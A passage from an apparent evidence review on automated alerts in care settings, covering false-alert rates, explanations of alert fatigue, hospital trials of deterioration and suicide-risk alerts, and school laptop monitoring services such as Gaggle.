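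*Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) tested wearable sensors on nine residents of a Canadian care home for a total of 214 hours. The system detected the only fall and raised ten false alarms. At that rate, 50 residents wearing the sensors for 12 hours a day would set off about 28 false alarms daily. The system had raised no false alarms in nearly 29 hours with five young adults.

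| Evaluation | Comparison | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capstick and colleagues, call-outs | Homes without lamps | Not counted | Not given |
| Capstick and colleagues, falls and response times | Before and after launch | Staff comments only | Not given |
| Maher and colleagues | None | 4,930 in 12 weeks | 0.2% |
| Infrared sensors | None | 11 in a year | 8% |
| Wearable sensors | None | 10 in 214 hours | 9% |

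The studies that counted false alerts had no comparison group and recorded very few falls, so their PPVs are rough estimates. The evaluation with the best comparison group did not count false alerts. Laboratory tests do not provide this missing evidence. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* lists a device that was 100% accurate on 35 simulated falls by seven people, but the device is still a prototype.

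Staff could count false alerts without a separate study. Nobi's app already lets them record what caused an alert when they close it. If they always did this, each home could calculate its PPV every month, and buyers could ask for figures from similar homes.

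## Studies of staff and alert fatigue

Staff who receive many alerts that need no action often start to respond more slowly, do less about each one, or stop responding. Researchers call this alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, especially intensive care units. Research in care homes consists mainly of interviews and observation at a few sites. At one of these, staff complained of fatigue with only four or five fall alerts a day.

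### Distrust, overload and habituation

PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide from a US government patient safety website, attributes alert fatigue to the large number of alerts and the unimportance of most of them. These are separate causes, and repetition alone may be a third.

Under the distrust explanation, staff learn that most alerts are false and so answer fewer of them. In the strict version, known as probability matching, a carer who finds that 30% of alerts are true answers about 30% of all alerts. Under the overload explanation, staff may believe the alerts but don't have time to answer them all. Under the habituation explanation, people respond less to any repeated signal, much as they stop noticing a ticking clock.

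| Explanation | What it predicts | Remedy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Responses depend on the share of alerts that are true, even when alerts are few | Raise the PPV |
| Overload | Responses get worse with more alerts or fewer staff, even when every alert is true | Send fewer alerts, add staff or divide the work differently |
| Habituation | Responses weaken with repetition, even when alerts are true and staff have time | Cut repeats and make urgent signals distinctive |

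Fixing one cause of alert fatigue can leave another in place. If a home halved both its true and its false alerts, carers would have more time for each alert, but they would have no more reason to believe it because the same share would be false.

Distrust can also be reasonable. If 1% of alerts are true and each check takes five minutes, staff spend more than eight hours on checks for each real event they find. A carer who finishes helping one resident before she answers such an alert may be choosing sensibly. But true alerts look the same as false ones, so she also delays her response to real events.

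### Experiments with false alarms

Experiments can help separate these explanations because the researchers control how often an alarm is wrong. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) tested warning sounds on people looking for hazards in road scenes. In the first experiment, the unreliable warnings came at the wrong time. An early warning helped people spot the hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In the second experiment, some warnings were false alarms, and the warnings did not help people at any level of reliability.

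This suggests that false alarms do more damage than badly timed ones. The result fits poorly with strict probability matching, which would lead people to use the more reliable warnings more. But hazards were also more common in one experiment than in the other, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

An experiment on Australian magpies came closer to separating distrust from habituation. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, researchers played the birds eight alarm calls, with or without a snake present. Without a snake, the birds spent 59% of their time on the lookout after the first call and 9% after the eighth. With a snake, the share fell from 72% to 56%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

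Both groups heard the same number of calls, so repetition alone can't explain why one group stopped reacting. However, seeing a snake gives a magpie a reason to stay alert regardless of the calls. Birds' behavior is also weak evidence of how nurses respond to messages on their phones.

### How quickly staff respond at work

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 monitor alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 86% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose electrode. The two larger departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour.

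Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones about patients' vital signs. Both times rose when there were more alarms. An extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones.

That pattern looks more like staff setting priorities than general habituation, which should have slowed their response to severe alarms too. But Johansson and colleagues could not tell which alarms were true. Staff may have put off the less severe ones for lack of time or because they had learned those alarms rarely mattered. Busier hours also had more nurses on duty, which may have hidden some of the effect of a heavier load.

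Nursing home call lights provide better evidence of overload, because residents switch them on themselves to ask for help. In *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, researchers timed 201 calls in a 300-bed home in New York State. Staff missed the home's five-minute target half the time. They cancelled 20 of the calls without helping straight away because they had too much other work, and sometimes forgot to come back. The researchers chose this home partly because of many complaints about slow responses, so other homes may do better. But distrust of a faulty sensor cannot explain the delays, and alerts from a perfectly accurate sensor would have had to wait for the same busy staff.

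Habituation is harder to isolate at work. For *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (2024), Mosch, Sümer and colleagues observed staff in a German intensive care unit for 102 hours. Nurses and doctors unconsciously adapted to patterns of alarms, and the unit had no agreed procedure for handling alarms. The adaptation may have been habituation, or staff may have learned which patterns usually meant nothing.

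Many studies measure alert fatigue by asking nurses about it. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 93% of nurses said fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Another review, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, found that more than half of nurses disable or silence alarms. Neither figure measures how often this harms patients. PSNet points out that clinicians should ignore most of the alerts they get, because most are unimportant.

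A more useful measure would be how quickly staff reach real events when alerts are frequent and when they are rare. The Lancashire homes with ceiling lamps could already measure this.

### An assisted living community where staff rarely watched the videos

University researchers had spent 15 years developing a sensor system with the staff of an assisted living community in the American Midwest. In *Social practices of nurse care coordination using sensor technologies*, Jahnke, Riedel and colleagues (2021) studied what happened after a private company took over management of the nurses. They interviewed five staff, four of whom had worked there for less than six months, and then showed their findings to six of the developers.

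One fall-alert system covered 33 residents and sent four or five alerts a day. All five staff complained about false alerts. Thrown blankets and pets jumping on furniture set off the sensors, and one worker said that "nine out of ten times they are not real". If each check took five minutes, staff would spend less than half an hour a day on them, so the number of alerts alone does not explain the fatigue, and distrust of the alerts is a more likely cause.

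The developers had planned for false alerts. Each fall alert came with a short video showing the resident as a silhouette, so staff could properly review the alert and dismiss a false one without walking to the room. But staff rarely watched the videos. When the researchers described the complaints about false alerts, one developer asked, "They're not even looking at the phone?" The newer work phones received alerts only by email, where they got lost among other messages. The older phones could receive texts, but their batteries ran down too fast.

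The system also emailed warnings of possible illness to tablets that the nurses did not use. Staff used a feedback button to report false alerts, believing that the developers would correct them. But the developers had intended the button for logging residents' health and rarely read the entries. One worker said that the same alerts kept coming after she sent feedback.

Staff had not given up on the system. Several said it had caught falls or urinary infections early. But two said that many falls happened in bathrooms, which the sensors did not cover, so staff could not take the absence of an alert as proof that a resident was safe. Another worried that if even two alerts in 20 were false, staff would put the alerts at the bottom of their list. Taken literally, this means that a PPV of 90% would not be enough, and few monitoring systems come close to that. This was one worker's passing remark,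 but it suggests that better accuracy alone may not restore trust.

Jahnke and colleagues conducted only five interviews, too few to establish how common these problems are elsewhere. Their study does show how a change of phones can remove a system's check on false alerts, even when the sensors and software stay the same.

### Alarms in American, British and Dutch homes

*US and Dutch nurse experiences with fall prevention technology within nursing home* (Vandenberg, van Beijnum and colleagues, 2017) compared an American nursing home with a Dutch one. The American home used audible alarms that did not indicate where staff should go. The Dutch home used infrared sensors that staff could adjust for each resident and that sent text alerts to the phones of the staff assigned to that resident. Falls were a major problem in the American home and a minor one in the Dutch home.

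The comparison cannot show that the texts made the difference, because the homes also had different attitudes to falls. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, quotes a description of the American approach as "everybody's supposed to be listening", which led to uncoordinated responses. Managers in the Dutch home were more relaxed about falls and gave more weight to residents' freedom. Vandenberg and colleagues concluded that a home's safety culture and its choice of technology are closely linked.

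In the three UK homes studied in *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, every alarm went to all the wall units or pagers in the building. Staff often set off the bed sensors by accident while caring for a resident, and these false alerts reached colleagues in other parts of the home. Even so, staff seemed to like the wall units because the units made them more aware of possible incidents.

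*Zo gaat verpleeghuis Sint Anna de strijd aan met alarm-moeheid onder medewerkers* (Bremmers, 2026) describes a dashboard that brings together all the alarm signals at Sint Anna, a nursing home in Boxmeer, the Netherlands. The home has started tracking its alarms as part of an effort to reduce those with "no real emergency" behind them. Guidance in the Richtlijnendatabase, a Dutch database of clinical guidelines, recommends periodically reviewing which alarms a system should pass on to staff. According to the guidance, most new systems can count alarms and display the totals.

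Counting alerts can show where the burden on staff comes from, though counting alone does not reduce it. If one room produces a third of a home's alerts, staff can deal with that room's alerts without changing the settings for other residents.

### What false alerts cost staff and residents

The share of staff time that false alerts take depends on how many staff are on duty. At Ohio's average overnight staffing, a home with 50 residents would have three or four aides. One five-minute check an hour would take about 2% of their combined time, and ten would take nearly a quarter.

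The disruption is greater than those minutes suggest if a carer has to leave a resident half washed or stop partway through giving out medicines, which staff in South Australia complained about. Other residents also get less attention. Nurses in the hospital studies that Stephen and colleagues reviewed worried that patients with alarms took care away from patients without them. Some patients had learned to set off their alarm to get help faster.

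Janus, Kosters and colleagues, who reviewed research on sound in nursing homes, report that residents with dementia are sensitive to harmful noise. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments said that beeping worried patients, particularly those with dementia, who did not know why nobody was responding. Some staff in Stephen and colleagues' review believed that alarms made residents more agitated and so contributed to falls. In one study in that review, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff.

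In *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, staff in long-term care said a sleep sensor meant fewer intrusive checks at night. They trusted it more when alerts arrived on time and training was good. A silent alert to a carer's phone may therefore disturb residents less than a bedside alarm or an hourly visit, as long as staff can rely on it.

The most serious consequence of alert fatigue is that staff miss a real event. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* cites 98 alarm-related injuries, 80 of them fatal, reported between January 2009 and June 2012 to the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. PSNet cites a *Boston Globe* investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to respond properly to monitor alarms. Alert fatigue probably did not cause all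 of these injuries and deaths, because staff can also miss an alarm when they are out of earshot or someone has set it up wrongly. These figures come from hospitals and do not show how often care home staff miss real events.

### Are 85% to 99% of alarms false?

Articles on alert fatigue often state that 85% to 99% of alarms are false. The numbers and the meaning both shift from one article to the next:

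| Source | Share of alarms | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* | 80% to 99% | False or clinically insignificant alarms |
| *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses* | 72% to 99% | False positives in intensive care |
| *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* | More than 80% | Alarms that need no clinical intervention |

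All three give the figure as background and did not measure it themselves. If a patient's oxygen level drops for a few seconds and then recovers, the alarm is true but the patient needs no treatment. An article that calls every such alarm false makes the monitors look less accurate than they are. The distinction between a false alarm and a true one that needs no treatment matters less for a nurse's workload, because she has to look either way.

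Alarm counts also change when later sources repeat them. PSNet reports that monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month, which it equates to 187 per patient per day. But 2 million alerts would be about 1,000 per bed per day. The smaller number may count only audible alarms.

Outside intensive care, the share of alerts that need no response depends heavily on the system. It was 99.8% for the Neo Care listening device and 62.5% for the phones in Harari and colleagues' study. In *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device*, a bed-exit sensor on a hospital ward for older people had a nuisance alarm rate of 32% and gave only 0.3 alarms per patient per day. That sensor had an easier task, because patients leave their beds far more often than they fall. The range "85% to 99%" is at best a rough description of hospital monitor alarms that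 need no treatment, and it is not a sound basis for predicting how a fall sensor will perform in a care home.

### Higher thresholds and pauses

A higher threshold addresses both distrust and overload, because it removes more false alerts than true ones. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which hospitals adjusted thresholds and prepared patients' skin so that electrodes stuck properly, which cut heart-monitor alarms by 9% to 50%. Improving electrode contact is safer than adjusting thresholds, because it removes false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to illness.

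Raising the threshold for everyone can cause a system to miss many events, as it did in the German fall-prediction study. Staff can reduce the number missed by changing the threshold only for people whose normal readings keep setting off alerts, such as a resident whose medication slows her pulse. They still risk missing a real drop in her pulse. Staff in the Swedish departments said they needed to adjust thresholds for individual patients but rarely did.

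A pause after each alert reduces repetition, so it mainly helps with habituation and overload. Longer pauses carry more risk. At the rate of 7.76 falls per 1,000 resident-days used earlier, the chance that an average resident falls is about 1 in 12,000 during a 15-minute pause and about 1 in 390 during an eight-hour pause. The real risk is probably higher, because a resident who has just set off an alert may still be trying to get up.

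Pausing alerts works worst for conditions that develop gradually, as in Tuttle and colleagues' simulation of muted sepsis alerts. A care home could briefly pause a bed sensor's alerts while a carer is in the room and have them resume automatically when the carer leaves.

### Named recipients and tiers of urgency

If a building-wide alarm reaches four carers, sending it to only one of them cuts interruptions by three quarters without removing any alerts. It also makes clear who should respond. A doctor in one of the Swedish departments said that alarms could keep beeping while the nurse was away because the other staff thought they were "someone else problem".

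An alert sent to one named carer may go unanswered if she is helping another resident, has left her phone somewhere or has a flat battery. Some care home staff in Stephen and colleagues' review avoided responsibility for alarms by turning them off or claiming that their pagers were broken. Others preferred building-wide alerts because sending alerts to named carers put too much work on a few people. Some hospitals expect everyone nearby to answer an alarm, which staff also found helpful. A compromise is to alert one carer first, then a second if the first does not accept the alert within a minute or two. This delays the response to some real falls but makes it less likely that nobody goes.

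Ranking alerts by urgency helps when staff cannot answer them all at once. PSNet recommends that only severe alerts interrupt people. The 11-second response to severe alarms in Sweden suggests that staff can keep answering the most urgent alarms quickly even when there are many others. But a quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for more than 14 minutes. Some had probably stopped sounding by then, since these alarms stop when the patient's readings return to normal.

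Tiers also depend on the system ranking events correctly. A care home might put a detected fall in the top tier and a resident sitting on the edge of the bed in a lower one. Staff would then reach fallen residents quickly, but might reach the resident on the bed too late to prevent a fall. A top tier also loses its value if too many of its alerts are unimportant. Doctors override most drug-safety warnings on hospital prescribing systems, including those marked critical.

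### Removing alerts

Some care homes have stopped using bed and chair alarms. Claims Journal (2016) describes Oakwood Village Prairie Ridge, a Wisconsin nursing home that removed them so that nurses would learn residents' routines and help residents before they tried to stand. Its director of nursing, Jenna Heim, said, "We're putting alarms on residents so we can forget about them." Under US inspectors' standards, homes should try to end the widespread use of audible bed and seat alarms, according to *Alarm free Environments Guidelines for a Safe Smooth Transition*, a guide from the insurer CNA.

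The best evidence on removal comes from an Australian hospital trial described by Stephen and colleagues. Researchers randomly assigned 18 wards to different approaches, and wards assigned to high alarm use did not have significantly fewer falls than those assigned to reduce or end it. Some wards had used alarms for only about 3% of patients beforehand, so removal would have changed little there. The trial also tested alarms meant to prevent falls. Removing an alert that detects a fall carries a different risk, because a resident may lie on the floor for hours before anyone finds her. Staff who doubted that alarms prevented falls still valued them for this reason.

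Fear of blame keeps many alerts in use. PSNet reports that developers have been reluctant to remove alerts in case a patient comes to harm without one. Hospital nurses in Stephen and colleagues' review worried that managers would not defend them if a patient without an alarm fell. Nursing homes that removed alarms addressed this fear by explaining the evidence to staff and families and changing their policies so that a nurse who did not use an alarm was following the rules.

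Before a care home removes an alert that nobody acts on, it should find out why staff ignore it. The alert may be useless, or staff may be too busy or have received too many false ones. In South Australia, at least one ignored alert was about a real fall. Comparing a few weeks of ignored alerts with incident reports or recordings would show how many real events the home would stop detecting.

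## Controlled trials of whether alerts improve care

To find out whether an alert helps patients, researchers have to compare people whose carers receive it with similar people whose carers don't. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where two large programmes reported fewer deaths. However, a 2026 review that pooled randomised trials found that no type of alert had a clear effect on deaths.

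### Why an accurate alert can fail and an imprecise one can help

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 randomised trials. It notes that an accurate model can still fail if it does not change anyone's decision, nobody is clearly responsible for acting, or staff have already spotted the problem.

Suppose two alert systems each identify ten patients a month who are getting worse. The first sends 20 alerts, so its PPV is 50%, but staff are already treating nine of the ten patients, and only one gets earlier help. The second sends 100 alerts, so its PPV is 10%, but staff had missed six of the ten. Those six get earlier help, as long as staff check all 100 alerts and the 90 needless checks don't keep them from other patients.

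Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model may be a real example of the second kind. It ranked patients no better than chance before doctors suspected sepsis, yet it seems to have sped up treatment. In a 2019 trial described in ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, researchers randomly divided 598 emergency patients into two groups. Staff received the alerts for 285 of them, while the system recorded the alerts for the other 313 without showing them to anyone. The first group got antibiotics sooner.

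Yin and colleagues point out that the model may not account for all of the improvement, because the trial also notified a pharmacist. When they pooled the trial with another on sepsis alerts in emergency departments, patients in the alert groups waited 11% less time for antibiotics on average. The uncertainty was large, ranging from a wait about half as long as usual to one 56% longer.

### CONCERN: an icon based on nurses' charting

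Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes than hospital rules require. Doctors may not notice this. The CONCERN early warning system uses machine learning on these charting patterns to estimate whether a patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. It shows a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The icon updates every hour. It adds very little alert burden because it never interrupts anyone.

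Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern US to show staff the icon or not, with 37 units in each group. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems between 2020 and 2022. Rules on when to call for help stayed the same in both groups. The table counts only the first serious event of each hospital stay.

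| | Units with the icon | Usual care | Adjusted change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | −35.6% |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | −7.5% |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | +24.9% |

The rise in transfers to intensive care may be a good sign, since doctors who spot a problem earlier may move the patient sooner. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

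The analysis counted only each patient's first event, so if a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there, it counted the transfer but not the death. The icon led to more transfers, so it could have reduced the number of deaths counted without saving anyone. This probably does not explain the whole reduction. The adjusted figures imply about 100 more transfers and 100 fewer deaths than expected, so it could do so only if nearly all the extra patients transferred had died.

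By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units than the icon group, 12 compared with nine. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for whether a patient was in intensive care, but this would not fully correct for some of those units having sicker patients than others.

The researchers have since corrected the result for length of stay. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, a 2025 news release from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, said that CONCERN had shortened the average stay by more than half a day. The 2024 figures implied a reduction of about 9%, but Yin and colleagues give a corrected estimate of 4%.

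Version 1 of Epic's model probably alerted doctors to what they already suspected, whereas doctors can learn from CONCERN that a nurse is worried, which they may not know.

### Vanderbilt: a pop-up or a quiet notice about suicide risk

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of showing the same prediction in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. A model used each patient's record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days, and flagged anyone with a risk of 2% or more.

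Over six months, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alert designs. Both showed the line "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient summary, and one also gave the clinician a pop-up.

| | Pop-up | Quiet notice |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
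| Clinician recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with a similar predicted risk. The pop-up nearly tripled that rate, while the quiet notice did not appear to raise it. But clinicians who saw the pop-up chose not to assess the patient in 58% of visits, and when they did choose to, they often recorded no assessment.

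The trial was too small to show whether the pop-up prevented suicide attempts. The researchers found no record in either group of suicidal thoughts or an attempt in the 30 days after any flagged visit. But the average predicted risk of about 3.3% implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records may have missed some attempts, for example if another hospital treated the patient, and the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics.

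The 71 clinicians in the trial received an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months. They might respond less often if they got four a day, so the 42% figure may not apply to systems that send more alerts.

CONCERN's quiet icon seems to have worked, although the quiet notice at Vanderbilt failed. This may be because ward staff already watch for patients who are getting worse, and the CONCERN icon appeared on the first screen they saw. A neurologist seeing a patient about a tremor has less reason to look for a line about suicide risk.

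### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The health system Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor in 19 hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2019, after a pilot in two others. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the programme. Every hour, a model used test results, vital signs and other data to estimate each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care. It raised an alert when the risk for the next 12 hours reached 8%.

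Ward staff did not see these alerts. A specially trained remote nurse received each one and read the patient's chart. She then contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the patient's doctor. The doctor could start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange urgent palliative care. The remote nurse followed the case to make sure staff completed the agreed steps.

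The remote nurses had evidence to check the alert against, unlike the monitoring centre in the South Australian trial. The rapid-response nurses were on duty day and night and had no regular patients, so an alert did not take them away from other patients. The model produced about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Escobar and his colleagues studied patients flagged after their hospital had joined. The comparison group included patients the model would have flagged at hospitals that had not yet joined, and patients from the year before the first hospital started.

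| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with an alert | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Admitted to intensive care during the stay | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjusting for differences between patients and changes over time, they estimated that the programme reduced the risk of death by 16%, or about one death avoided for every 26 flagged stays. Patients who did not trigger an alert did no worse, so the extra attention to flagged patients did not seem to harm the others.

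The alert that produced these results was usually wrong. In the comparison group, 21% of flagged patients went to intensive care at some point and 14% died in hospital. Even if these groups did not overlap, about two thirds of the alerts would have been false. The model also missed about half of the patients who deteriorated.

The programme was a staged rollout, not a randomised trial. Kaiser Permanente started with the three hospitals that had the most expected deaths and other serious outcomes, taking them in random order. It scheduled the other 16 largely by location and by when staff were available to set up the programme. Hospitals that joined later had more time to improve for unrelated reasons.

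Deaths after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals, but some of the drops seem too large for the programme to explain. At one hospital that joined in November 2018, the death rate fell from 23% to 9%, but the later figure is based on only 109 flagged stays. Chance and a general decline in deaths probably contributed. The adjusted estimate is more reliable than these raw figures, but it cannot rule out the effects of other changes that happened at about the same time.

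### Trials that found little or no benefit

An earlier randomised trial, reported by Kollef and colleagues in 2014, also sent alerts to a rapid-response team. Escobar writes that patients in the alert group went home sooner, but the alerts did not change deaths or admissions to intensive care. He also cites a 2019 study by Bedoya and colleagues of an automated version of the NEWS score, in which deaths did not change and nurses largely ignored the score.

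Staff can also ignore training offered with an alert. *Lessons learned from sepsis microlearning intervention* describes a randomised trial in which a sepsis alert offered a short lesson on treatment. The alert appeared more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lesson only 30 times, and patients did not get antibiotics any sooner.

Yin and colleagues pooled the most comparable trials of three types of hospital monitoring. The first applies fixed rules to readings that staff take periodically, the second uses a prediction model, and the third measures vital signs continuously. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care. The range in brackets has a 95% chance of containing the true value under their statistical model.

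| Type of monitoring | Odds ratio for death | Odds ratio for transfer to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Prediction model | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every range includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm, so the trials were too small to show whether alerts help or harm patients. The estimates for deaths used six trials with 13,716 patients or hospital stays. Yin and colleagues left out the Kaiser Permanente study because it was not randomised, and left CONCERN out of these estimates because it combined ordinary wards with intensive care.

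CoMET, published in 2026, was one of the trials behind the prediction-model estimates. Staff could see the model's output only for patients in certain beds, and they tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds. This could make the display look harmful even if it helped. It also suggests that staff found the display useful, but doesn't show that it saved lives.

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia offers some support for simple rules. According to NEJM Clinician, the trial included 60,000 adults and introduced a sepsis alert on 45 hospital wards at different, randomly chosen times. The alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor when at least two of three basic warning signs were present. When Yin and colleagues added SCREEN to their analysis, the odds ratio for death with fixed rules fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The range around the estimate narrowed to 0.53–1.41, which still includes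 no benefit.

The review found no randomised trial that directly compared fixed rules with prediction models. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a complex model will save more lives than a simple score, even if the model is more accurate.

### What the successful programmes share

CONCERN and Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor seem to have reduced deaths, and the Vanderbilt pop-up changed what clinicians did. All three limited how often they interrupted staff. CONCERN used an icon, the Advance Alert Monitor sent alerts to remote nurses, and the Vanderbilt model flagged only 8% of visits. Their developers also worked with clinicians or tested the systems in a few hospitals before wider use.

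Two of the three systems gave staff a specific next step. Kaiser Permanente had an agreed procedure for each alert, and the Vanderbilt pop-up linked to a form for assessing suicide risk. CONCERN added no new procedure, but wards already had rules for patients who were getting worse.

These features are sensible, but the trials do not prove that they caused the success. Kollef and colleagues also sent their alerts to a rapid-response team, and deaths did not fall. To test one feature, researchers would need to change it and keep everything else the same. The Vanderbilt trial did this for the pop-up, but it measured whether clinicians assessed patients and was too small to detect an effect on suicide attempts.

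### Separating the model from the response team

Kaiser Permanente introduced a model, remote nurses, dedicated rapid-response nurses, staff training and new palliative care procedures as one programme. Comparing hospitals with and without the programme measures the combined effect of these changes. Deaths might have fallen just as much if a hospital had hired the same nurses without the model and asked them to check on whichever patients looked most ill.

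Escobar and his colleagues looked for changes in care that might explain the result, such as more frequent checks of vital signs or different treatments, but found no clinically significant differences. They therefore could not rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture had reduced deaths.

Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that falls dropped in a pilot unit at Emory Healthcare in Georgia that used sensors to detect when a patient was about to get out of bed. But nurses and managers also changed how they worked with the sensors, so the pilot could not show how much of the drop came from the sensors themselves.

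Researchers can test the parts of a programme separately. To test the model, they could give two groups of hospitals the same response team but have one group use a simple score instead of the model. To test the alert, they could monitor all patients with the same equipment but silence the alerts for half of them. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a London trial of the second kind. All 200 patients are to wear the same monitors, but staff will receive alerts for only half of them.

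A third method is to vary who gets the alert. Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists SEPTIC, a randomised trial that divided 25,668 emergency patients into four groups to test prompts to nurses and to prescribers. This design can show whether prompting both works better than prompting either alone.

A staged rollout also provides stronger evidence when its order is random. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan to introduce cardiac arrest alerts in South Korean hospitals this way. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which supplies the system, so independent analysis of the results would be valuable.

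### Trials in care homes and private homes

There is less controlled research outside ordinary hospitals. Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues (2026) note in *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* that work on predicting deterioration has focused on acute hospitals. They developed a model for a post-acute hospital in Toronto, which cares for patients recovering after an acute hospital stay. Such hospitals tend to have less data on vital signs and less developed computer systems, which makes AI harder to introduce. Many care homes have the same difficulties.

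The review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a much larger study, in which Barrett and colleagues followed 218 American nursing homes for 11 quarters. All the homes used the same electronic records, and 94 also had an AI feature called Clinical Advanced Insights. The researchers compared changes in measures of care quality between homes with and without the feature.

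All the homes used the same records system, so the comparison focuses on the AI feature, but nobody assigned that feature at random. A home that adds AI may have more money, better managers or other plans to improve care, and any of these could raise its quality scores. The quality measures came mainly from residents' routine assessments, so they would not measure how quickly staff responded to an alert.

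Home care has at least one randomised trial, the CSIRO study of activity sensors, but it did not test urgent alerts. The Lancashire evaluation of fall-alert lamps included comparison homes but was not randomised.

A care home trial could use the silent mode that many systems already have. Researchers would install sensors in every home and randomly choose which homes receive live alerts first, while the others stay in silent mode. They could then compare injuries, time spent on the floor, ambulance calls and false alerts between the two groups.

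## Records of alerts that reached police, parents or emergency services

Most of the public evidence about AI alerts that reach parents or police comes from American schools. It consists mainly of news reports, court cases, suppliers' own figures and a few counts that journalists obtained from school districts. Many of these schools use software to search what pupils write on school laptops and accounts for signs of self-harm, abuse or violence. Almost half of US schoolchildren are monitored for risk of self-harm or suicide, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024).

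### From a pupil's laptop to a phone call

About 1,500 school districts use software from the American company Gaggle to monitor around 6 million pupils, according to an investigation by the *Seattle Times* and the Associated Press, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). An algorithm scans what pupils write and search for, day and night, and passes anything worrying to Gaggle's staff.

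Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center* describes how its staff review flagged items. One employee reads the item and the text around it, and dismisses it if it is a false alert. Otherwise, a second employee decides how serious and urgent it is. Gaggle emails the school if the matter can wait and phones if someone may be in immediate danger. Gaggle says its staff ask the police to check on a child only if the child's life seems to be in imminent danger and the school has not responded to three attempts at contact.

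These Gaggle employees fully review alerts, because they can read the pupil's writing and stop the alert. But they know nothing about the pupil's background, so they have to guess from the text whether an essay about suicide is last week's homework, which a teacher would recognise.

Gaggle's staff remove most of the false alerts when they review what the AI flags. McIntosh-Goldman (2025), in *Unlocking Student Safety*, a post on Gaggle's blog, says the staff sent schools alerts for less than 3% of what the AI flagged that school year. Gaggle sells this review, so it has a reason to stress how often the AI is wrong.

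O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 suppliers of school monitoring services. Only six reported having a human review team, and two said their own staff might contact the police. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, so their alerts can arrive when nobody is at school to answer.

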